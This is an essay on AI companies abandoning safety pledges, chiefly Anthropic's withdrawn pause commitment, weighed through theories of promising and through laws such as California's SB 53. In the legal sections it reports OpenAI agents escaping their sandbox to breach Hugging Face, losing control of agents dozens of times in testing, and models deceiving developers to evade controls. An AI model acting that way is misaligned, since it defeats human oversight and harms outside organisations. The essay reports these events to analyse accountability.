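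Officials should look at why a company dropped a pledge, because different reasons have different implications for legislation. If it dropped the pledge because rivals would overtake it, that supports passing a law, which would bind the rivals too. If it dropped the pledge because nobody knows how to build the safeguards in time, a law requiring them would stop development, possibly for years. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should know they would be voting for a halt. Anthropic gave both reasons.

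Karnofsky accepted that the rewrite would show regulators that companies don't plan to take the most demanding precautions alone. He thought companies had no such plans whether or not Anthropic changed its policy, and he agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies". If he is right, the old pledge gave officials false reassurance, and withdrawing it was more honest than keeping it. One critic answered that Anthropic should be repeating such an important conclusion as loudly as it could, rather than leaving it in a single sentence deep in a long post.

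The lack of regulation also helped to end the pledge. An Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy in 2023 said its benefits had always depended heavily on governments turning such policies into law. By 2026 he thought this extremely unlikely, so the company had moved to a policy based on transparency. Companies were relying on governments to make the pledge safe to keep, but some officials may have seen the pledge as a reason to delay regulation.

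Anthropic has made recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. Mowshowitz similarly read the company's October prospectus to mean that it would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's training delay, revealed a month later, was an exception. Legislators can now put the industry-wide recommendations into a bill and see whether Anthropic campaigns for it.

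So far, officials seem to have learned less from dropped pledges than from accidents. The White House meeting followed months of hacking incidents and calls from developers to slow down. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all loosened important pledges by February 2026, and none of those changes brought a comparable response from Washington.

### When a safety reputation brings political trouble

Anthropic's safety positions may have worsened its relations with the federal government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts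 and trouble getting visas for staff.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that such warnings are routine, particularly for companies that sell to the government. But Anthropic could point to real disputes, including its court case over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls on its models. The prospectus doesn't name Trump, who had mocked Amodei on social media in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic told investors it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

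This is not direct evidence that safety pledges cause a backlash. Anthropic's critics in government objected to its lobbying, its executives' statements and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but showed little sign of caring about the pause pledge. Dropping that pledge in February didn't protect the company, since the Pentagon imposed the supply-chain label within two weeks.

It does count against the idea that a company can get lighter regulation for itself by building a reputation for safety. If pledges delay a law, the whole industry benefits, but a company that stands out for its views on safety may face the political backlash alone. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would do better to sign the same pledges as everyone else and otherwise keep quiet about safety.

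## Is it wrong to withdraw a safety promise, and does it matter whether the company gained?

Whether it is wrong to withdraw a safety promise depends on why promises bind anyone, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Evidence about what a company gained from customers, staff, investors and regulators can't settle the question. A company can wrong the people who trusted its pledge even if it lost money on it, and it can have good reason to withdraw a pledge that was profitable.

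### Why promises bind

Suppose Ana tells Ben she will drive him to the airport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several theories of why she must now do it, and three are especially useful for judging company pledges.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon bases Ana's obligation on the assurance she gave Ben. She knew that he wanted to be sure of a lift, she set out to make him sure, and both of them knew this. On Scanlon's principle, she must drive him unless he lets her off or she has a special justification. If she fails to do so without either, she wrongs him even if he still catches his flight, because she deliberately led him to count on her. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who saw a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, thought that a broken promise wrongs people only if they suffer some loss.

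Joseph Raz and David Owens hold that Ana gave Ben a right. They think people have a "normative power", the ability to create duties for themselves just by declaring them. Owens thinks this power exists because people want authority over one another's actions. On his view, it is now up to Ben whether Ana drives. Raz thinks the power exists because binding ourselves makes it easier to cooperate. On both views, Ben has his right even if he doubts Ana will turn up. Raz thinks institutions can have such powers too, though for somewhat different reasons.

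David Hume and John Rawls start from the social practice of promising. Hume argued that a promise makes no sense without a human convention, which people first follow out of self-interest because they need others to trust them. Rawls argued that anyone who takes advantage of a fair practice must follow its rules, so Ana would be free-riding if she stayed at home. Scanlon objected that Ana would mainly be letting down Ben, not everyone who makes promises.

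Scanlon's objection is weaker for AI safety pledges, which often aren't made to one particular person. Much of the damage from breaking one is to the credibility of other pledges. If governments and rivals stop believing what AI companies promise, a sincere company loses an easy way to reassure them.

Rawls's theory is the only one of the three in which benefiting helps create the obligation. But the benefit he meant is living with a practice that lets people trust each other's word. A company that lost money on a particular pledge has still had that benefit.

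### Who received the pledge, and who can cancel it?

Companies made the 2023 White House commitments to a government, which could in principle release the companies from them. Anthropic addressed its Responsible Scaling Policy to the public, which could mean its staff, its investors, officials, or anyone its models might harm, and most of those people have never heard of the policy.

Many theories of promising require the recipient to accept the promise in some way. The philosopher Hallie Liberto argues that people who were absent or unidentified when a promise was made can accept it later. On that view, an engineer who first read Anthropic's policy in 2025 could accept a promise from 2023. People who never read the policy have a weaker claim to be recipients of the promise, even though a pause would have protected them just as much.

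Ben can release Ana from her promise in one sentence, but the public can't meet and vote to release Anthropic, even if keeping the promise would be a disaster. Roth points out in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that Ben's power to release Ana gives him some responsibility to use it when he should. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the company's trustees, but the board is part of the company that made the promise. Thomas Hobbes thought that people can't be bound by promises to themselves, because whoever "can bind, can release". If the board's vote alone was enough to cancel the duty, the policy was closer to a resolution the company made to itself than a promise to the public.

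It is more sensible to read a public pledge as lasting on the terms the company announced. The view that only the public could release Anthropic is no more plausible than its opposite, because the pledge would then last forever, however foolish it became.

A safety pledge may instead be more like a doctor's oath. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths bind people without being owed to anyone in particular. In that case, breaking a pledge could be wrong even if nobody has the standing to forgive it.

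### Does a right to amend remove the obligation?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the pause conditions were clear. He later said he hadn't been discussing whether they might change. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka answered with an analogy about LessWrong, the forum he runs.

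A user worries that LessWrong might pass private messages to outsiders. Habryka replies that the privacy policy plainly commits the site never to do so, and suggests the user can't have read it. A week later he invokes sub-entry 58, which lets him change the policy at any time, and passes the messages to outsiders. When the user complains, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood.

The analogy is unfair to Anthropic in two ways. The company said early on that its policy would evolve, and didn't hide this in fine print. It also withdrew its pledge before any model required a pause, whereas the user in the analogy is harmed immediately. But Habryka is right that a user who asks what will happen to their private messages wants more than a description of the current rules.

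Because Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its 2023 policy, readers couldn't reasonably expect every line to stay the same. They could still expect Anthropic to follow the policy until it changed, to change it openly, and to use amendments for the kind of purpose it had described. A commenter, aysja, wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

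Karnofsky may well have expected that himself, but on Scanlon's theory what matters is what Anthropic led other people to expect. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company described its October 2024 revision as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Readers could fairly conclude that amendments would leave this commitment in place, so a general right to amend the policy is a poor defense for withdrawing that commitment.

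On the theories of Raz and Owens, whether Anthropic did wrong depends on what right it gave people. If it promised only to follow whichever policy was in force, it kept its word, but a promise not to train dangerous models without safeguards would have given people a broader right. Anthropic used both kinds of language, so the fairest conclusion is that its right to amend the policy weakened the obligation without removing it. The company could withdraw the pledge for a serious enough reason, but not just because the pledge had become hard to keep.

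### Testing the excuses

Between 2023 and 2026, governments that had been holding summits on AI risk became much less interested in regulating it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", in a post reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is a reasonable excuse if the company expected laws to bind its rivals too. But Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update", and that for him the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. The longer Anthropic knew about the change, the less it excuses the company for repeating the promise in the meantime.

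A company has a weaker excuse for withdrawing a promise if it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. Hobbes thought that only something new could cancel an agreement, and that an obstacle that hadn't stopped someone from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing". Competition between AI companies was obvious in 2023, and METR's original proposal for this kind of safety policy discussed what to do if rivals rushed ahead.

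Some people also foresaw the security problem. Habryka says he told many Anthropic employees that the company couldn't protect its model weights from state-backed hackers and would change the standard before it had to meet it. He says they dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts. Karnofsky, who was promoting these policies from outside Anthropic in 2023, already thought such protection was out of reach if very powerful AI came soon. He assumed companies would object to anything they couldn't do, and that people would eventually "figure something out".

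That doesn't prove that Anthropic made the promise in bad faith. In 2023 nobody knew how soon such models would arrive, and people often make promises that bad luck could prevent them from keeping. But a company that foresees an obstacle can write it into the promise as a condition. If it leaves the condition out, the promise sounds firmer and probably earns more trust, and the company can't fairly ask others later to treat the promise as if it had included the condition.

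In a mutual agreement, one side's failure can free the other. Anthropic had no such agreement with its rivals, and the people who trusted its policy had broken no promise, so what rivals did matters only if Anthropic's promise depended on it. As aysja pointed out, Anthropic said in the first version of the policy that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose one. The only exception was for an extreme emergency.

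The wider escape clause of October 2024 gives Anthropic a better case, because careful readers then knew that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the commitment in advance instead of using the clause, so it didn't have to show that any rival had met the clause's conditions.

The claim that keeping the promise would do harm is the best of these excuses. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not going. Ross thought it right to miss the meeting. But he also thought that keeping promises normally comes before doing good, and gives way only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

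Anthropic argued that if it fell behind, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit" (quoted by Williams and Freund). If that is true, a great deal of good is at stake. But the promise was also important, because it concerned catastrophes and was meant for exactly the situation in which stopping would be expensive. The accident in Ross's example is also easy to recognize, while Anthropic's argument rests on a forecast of how an entire industry would behave, made by the company that a pause would hurt most.

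Karnofsky also described a harm already happening, the daily pressure not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. To aysja, this pressure was a reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself. Both can be right. The pressure may have been real, but Anthropic could have reduced it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It instead removed the pause, which was the remedy that demanded the least of the company.

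A good reason for withdrawing a promise excuses only the withdrawal. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that the company should never have published it and should still answer for breaking its promise. This view is more convincing than defending or condemning everything Anthropic did. A pause might have been a mistake in 2026, but that doesn't excuse making a careless promise in 2023 or letting people overestimate that promise for years.

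### What notice and reasons achieve

Neil MacCormick and several other philosophers think that a promise creates only a duty to protect people from the harm of relying on it. A timely warning can satisfy that duty. If Ana has promised to drive Ben to the airport but phones the night before to cancel, he can book a taxi. On this view, Anthropic did much of what it owed by announcing the change before any model required a pause.

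Under most theories of promising, Ana has to do more than tell Ben she isn't coming and explain why. Under Scanlon's principle, Ben has to agree to release her from the promise, and she hasn't asked him to if she only tells him she isn't coming. Under Owens's theory, the decision belonged to Ben, so Ana has taken it from him even if she explains politely.

Notice also can't undo reliance that has already happened. A researcher who learned of the change in February 2026 could resign the next day, but couldn't get back two years of work. Anthropic could also have told outsiders earlier that it was considering a change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that staff had wide access to early discussion of a new approach by January 2025, and that a draft similar to the final policy had been even more widely visible for at least three months. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the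 change only "very recently", so Anthropic couldn't have announced a final decision much sooner.

A company that gives its reasons lets people judge whether the withdrawal was justified, and treats them as owed an explanation. Anthropic did this unusually well. But even after a completely convincing explanation, a company may still owe people something more. Ross argued that the duty to keep a promise remains even when something weightier overrides it and we are right to break the promise, so we should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person somehow.

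Anthropic's staff differed on this. Karnofsky said he was sad about the political environment but "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. Thomas thought the new policy was better but still felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version. Thomas also said Anthropic and many of its employees, Thomas included, had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they should have, and that this "merits criticism". This admission is close to what Ross had in mind, though it came from an individual and not the company.

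### What the company gained and what others lost

Lon Fuller, a law professor, and William Perdue, then a law student, wrote the classic analysis of what courts might try to achieve when someone breaks a contract. Most safety pledges aren't contracts, but the same analysis helps to sort out moral debts. Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, described three interests that a court might protect:

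- the restitution interest, by making the promise-breaker give back what it gained at the other person's expense
- the reliance interest, by returning the person who trusted the promise to where he or she was before it, which can include making up for opportunities turned down
- the expectation interest, by giving that person the value of what was promised

Fuller and Perdue thought that ordinary ideas of justice support restitution most strongly and expectation least. Following Aristotle, they reasoned that if one person loses a unit and the other gains it, the gap between them grows by two units.

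In an invented example, a researcher has two similar job offers in early 2024. One company offers $600,000 a year. The other offers $450,000 but has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and the researcher accepts its offer because of that promise. Two years later, the company withdraws the promise.

The researcher's reliance loss is the $300,000 more that the other company would have paid. If the company that made the pledge would have had to pay $600,000 a year without it, that company has also saved $300,000, which restitution would take back. The expectation interest is harder to put a figure on, because the researcher was promised a job at a company that would stop when it had to, and most of the benefit of stopping would have gone to other people.

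The next table changes one fact at a time.

| What is different | Company's gain from the pledge | Researcher's loss from trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Without the pledge, the company could have hired someone equally good for $500,000 a year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| The pledge made the company spend $300,000 on tests it wouldn't otherwise have run | None | $300,000 |
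| The researcher would have taken the job at $450,000 anyway | None | None |

The company withdraws the same promise in every row. If it spent its savings on extra tests, it made nothing from the pledge, but the researcher is still $300,000 worse off. If the researcher would have taken the job anyway, nobody gained or lost money. Thomson would say that the company wronged nobody in that case. Scanlon, Raz and Owens would say that it may have, because it gave an assurance or a right and then took it back. A company can therefore be wrong to break a promise even if it made no profit from it.

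If the job came with shares that are now worth $1 million, and the other job had none, the researcher is $700,000 better off overall and has no financial loss to recover. Many Anthropic employees may be in a similar position. Some could still regret spending years speeding up a technology they had hoped their employer would be willing to stop.

A company's gain still affects how much it owes. A company that kept the $300,000 has money it got because someone trusted it, so it has a stronger duty to give something back than one that spent the money on safety. Ross lists reparation for wrongs and gratitude for services as separate duties, and a company that hired people for less pay because they believed its promise may owe both.

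A company's gain can also be a rough measure of harm when the losses are too scattered to add up. Fuller and Perdue cite a US Supreme Court case from the 1890s about a company that broke a promise not to compete. The court limited the damages to the company's profit, partly because it had no good way to work out how much business the other side had lost. Nobody could list everyone who took a job, defended Anthropic or dropped a campaign because of the pause pledge, so an estimate of what Anthropic gained might be the best available guide to the harm.

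But some of a company's gain may come from people who lost nothing, such as customers who liked its image and got a good product. Fuller and Perdue recognized that a promise-breaker's gain can come from somewhere other than the person it let down. *Better than Fuller* goes further and argues that lawyers should remove restitution from contract law, keeping only reliance and expectation. For a safety pledge, it would make more sense to spend such gains on the pledge's original purpose than to divide them among people who believed it.

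The expectation interest may matter more for safety pledges than for contracts. People endangered by a model would want the company to have kept its promise, and no payment after a catastrophe could substitute for that. No model had triggered a pause when Anthropic withdrew its pledge, but the withdrawal took away people's assurance that the company would pause if one did.

Past gains also affect how much to trust the next promise. If a company gained from a pledge and lost little by dropping it, it has less reason to avoid doing the same again, even if everyone involved was sincere. People can reasonably ask such a company for more than another promise.

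### Mowshowitz's case against Anthropic

In his essay on Anthropic's new policy, subtitled "A Matter of Trust" and published on 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz concludes that the company broke promises and benefited from people's reactions to those promises.

He thanks Anthropic for admitting that it wasn't going to keep its old commitments. He says this early admission showed more integrity than breaking them silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. He adds that almost nobody, even among people who want Anthropic to stop, thinks it should pause only because it once said it would. But even when a company is right to break a promise, it still faces the consequences.

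Mowshowitz then argues that the promise was firmer than Anthropic now suggests. He thinks a company should say so if its commitment depends on what other companies do. The earlier versions read to him like a plan for emergencies, which is very different from holding back only if everyone else does. He relies heavily on Habryka's account of employees who said the policy bound the company in advance, and on Hubinger's scornful reply to the critic in 2023.

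The main benefit Mowshowitz has in mind is that many people who feared AI accepted Anthropic's work because they thought the company would stop if the danger grew too great. He quotes Habryka, who says that employees gained "social license" to work there, were left alone by critics, and are now worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Mowshowitz doesn't think outsiders can reasonably treat this as an accident.

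Mowshowitz also sees a pattern. People who had complained that Anthropic was pushing the frontier of AI got much the same answer, that it had never promised not to. He asks why anyone should now believe the company's new commitments, and he wants it to stop using the word "commitment" and say what it "intends" to do. He has more hope that an AI company will take a stand today, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, than that it will keep a promise to take one later.

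Finally, he argues that the damage extends beyond Anthropic. When a company known for caution says it can't hold back alone, others become less willing to make sacrifices, and agreements between companies and governments become harder to reach.

Much of this is persuasive, but the claim that the company benefited rests more on inference than on evidence. The best support for it is an exchange he reprints. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked whether Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, argue for voluntary measures when governments might have accepted stricter ones, and perhaps raise money. Thomas replied that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. Thomas also thought the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely, and wouldn't discuss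 fundraising. An employee's concession about hiring is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion, but it doesn't show how many people the policy attracted.

The suggestion that the false impression was deliberate is less convincing. Thomas says that the early versions were enormously ambiguous and that no secret version existed to settle the ambiguities. Sincere employees could have read them in the way that made them most comfortable with their jobs. Anthropic is still responsible for not correcting those employees, but failing to correct a convenient misunderstanding is less wrong than planning one.

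Mowshowitz also goes too far when he says that only statements of intent remain. In the new policy, Anthropic still says it will do some things regardless of what its rivals do, and outsiders can tell if it doesn't. He predicted that Anthropic wouldn't pause, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if it ever did so for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week training delay that Amodei revealed in November is the first real test of that prediction, but it is probably too short to refute him.

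### Replies to the criticism

Karnofsky objects to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonorable in itself. He wants people to ask whether each change is good, without presuming that change is bad. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would treat it as a "sacred cow". Punishing companies for revising their policies could also make them afraid to admit mistakes.

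This is a serious point, because the world isn't obviously safer if companies promise almost nothing. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was what enforced the pledges. A voluntary pledge has force only if breaking it hurts the company, so Karnofsky can't treat the anger as a reason for having no such pledges. The two positions are easier to reconcile if critics direct their anger at overselling. A company that had called its first policy a trial, and corrected employees who described it as binding, could have changed it with little blame, though people would probably have trusted the company less in the meantime.

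Thomas replies differently, arguing that Anthropic follows its current policy, that people should criticize it loudly if it doesn't, and that hardly any organization should make permanent promises. Thomas would rather critics focus on whether the new policy works. That is good advice about the future, but it doesn't help someone who made a decision in 2024 based on what Anthropic said then.

The harshest reply is that nobody should have relied on the pledge, because Anthropic could amend it, no court would enforce it, and the company stood to gain enormously by carrying on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later, with one partial exception. During the earlier argument over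 whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, one forum user wrote "that's on you" of anyone who had formed strong expectations from so little evidence.

The philosopher Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises bind because of the expectations they create, this friend seems to owe nothing, which is hard to accept. By the same reasoning, a company could free itself from its promises by becoming notorious for breaking them. Raz's and Owens's theories avoid this result because they hold that a promise gives people a right whether or not they believe the promise.

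The reply is also awkward for Anthropic's defenders, because Habryka says that employees specifically told him to hold the company to the policy. In Thomson's terms, they invited him to rely on it, and someone who invites another person to rely on a promise can't then complain that it was foolish to do so.

The danger was also less obvious at the time than it may look now. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay searched for a written prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy would prove empty, and couldn't find one. Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff and others at an event in 2024, but most people weren't there.

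Still, how much a company owes people depends partly on how careful they should have been. An investor with lawyers could easily have found and understood the amendment clause. A young researcher who heard from senior staff that the policy was firm deserves more sympathy and, if the lost salary was real, some repayment. Anyone who has joined Anthropic since February 2026 because of a promise in its current policy has had much clearer warning.

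## What would make a safety pledge enforceable or harder to abandon?

A court will rarely order an AI developer to keep a safety pledge just because the company made one. But several laws penalize companies that mislead people about safety or ignore rules they have published. Companies can also write pledges that are harder to drop.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Penalty or remedy |
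|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The developer broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially false or misleading statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general; the Department of Financial Services also has enforcement powers | Similar failures | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
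| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | The developer broke the Act, on purpose or through negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | Court orders, refunds and, in some cases, fines |
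| US securities law | Investors and the federal securities regulator | A statement misled investors about something important; fraud suits also require proof of intent or recklessness | Damages or fines |

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal model use, but the law doesn't set how strict each approach has to be.

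A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can loosen a promise before explaining why.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption does not cover failing to follow the framework.

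Before passing the bill, legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. A company could owe more for several violations, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so the law also protects some whistleblowers. Employees responsible for managing serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports.

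The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for special protections against misbehavior by such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that this model couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test.

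OpenAI set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed. A company that can interpret its own rule on launch day will be tempted to choose the reading that lets it launch. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks.

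The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It added that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The law is less clear than that, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not have applied. The state would still have had to prove both the deception and the higher risk.

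In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

New York's RAISE Act has not yet been tested. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. They must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state seems to intend to enforce the law, since its attorney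 general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice also agree to send their frameworks and any updates to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission enforces the AI Act, the law behind the Code, and gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Fines are capped at 3% of revenue, which would be about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in Europe.

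But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act. A company that withdrew a stricter promise, such as a pledge to pause, would face no fine if it still met the Act's standard.

### How enforcement can reward a weaker framework

Suppose one developer promises to stop training if outside testers find that its model can evade monitoring, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The testers find the problem in both companies' models, and both keep training. Under a law like SB 53, the first company has broken its framework, while the second has probably complied. The law penalizes the company that made the more useful promise, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague ones.

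Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already responded to the incentive this creates by keeping their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies.

The same law does make a promise more believable if a company puts it in the legally binding document. A developer that moved its pause pledge there would risk a penalty for breaking it, which an insincere rival would rather avoid. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, so the extra credibility would come mainly from the risk of an embarrassing court case.

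Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum standards for every framework. New York may be able to set some of these without a new law, because the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's approach is also less vulnerable, because the Commission judges developers against the Act as well as against their own documents.

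### Deceptive claims about safety

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter argued that companies can't abandon voluntary commitments as freely as critics suppose. For example, a company that used its safety practices to promote a product and then dropped them could be liable for deceptive advertising.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims without proving that the company meant to deceive. Customers can't sue under the federal law it enforces, but many states let them sue under state law.

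These laws work better against false descriptions than against withdrawn promises. If a company says it monitors every test and it doesn't, the statement is false from the day it appears. A promise to pause is misleading when made only if the company doesn't mean it or makes it sound firmer than it is. Someone suing over Anthropic's pause pledge would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, most of whom had probably never heard of it.

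A privacy case from 2004 is a closer precedent for a loosened pledge. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal details. It began renting them out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC said it was unfair to apply the new policy to details that customers had given under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

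A similar principle for AI would let a company change what it promises new customers but not what it promised people who had already paid. That could work for a promise about handling customers' data. It wouldn't work for a promise to pause training, because a company can't pause for its old customers and continue for new ones.

Florida used consumer law to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's Attorney General accuses them of putting speed and profit ahead of safety while "falsely assuring users it was safe". PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit includes claims of deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

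### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with its alleged conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

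The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of people's and organizations' losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack.

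To prove the deception claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people. As attorney general, he doesn't have to find someone who relied on them and lost money, as a private plaintiff would. California courts can apply the $2,500 penalty separately to each misleading communication. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A company's many assurances could therefore cost it far more than one violation of SB 53.

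Another suit relies on California's computer crime law rather than on a company's promises. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of breaking that law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the group also relies on a state law, new this year, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If it succeeds, developers would be liable for such attacks whatever they had promised, so promising less would not help them in court.

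Other states are still investigating. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the attack on 4 August, and a subpoena followed later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). None of the suits appears to have reached a judgment.

### Investors and the "puffery" defense

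Shareholders who sue a company for fraud usually have to prove that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the statement caused them a loss. Buyers of newly issued shares can also sue over a misleading prospectus without proving intent. Anthropic has been open to both kinds of claim since it went public in November 2026.

Companies often reply that the statement was "puffery", meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code. Shareholders said the code had misled them, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such codes are "inherently aspirational".

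Investors in the coal company Massey Energy had more success when they sued over its safety claims after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey had published accident rates, which investors could check against other records. A judge let the case proceed, and it ended in a $265 million settlement.

A developer that says safety is central to its mission is probably protected from such a suit. One that says it will not train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards is more exposed, though it can point to any right it reserved to change its policy. The puffery defense, like SB 53, benefits companies that write vaguely.

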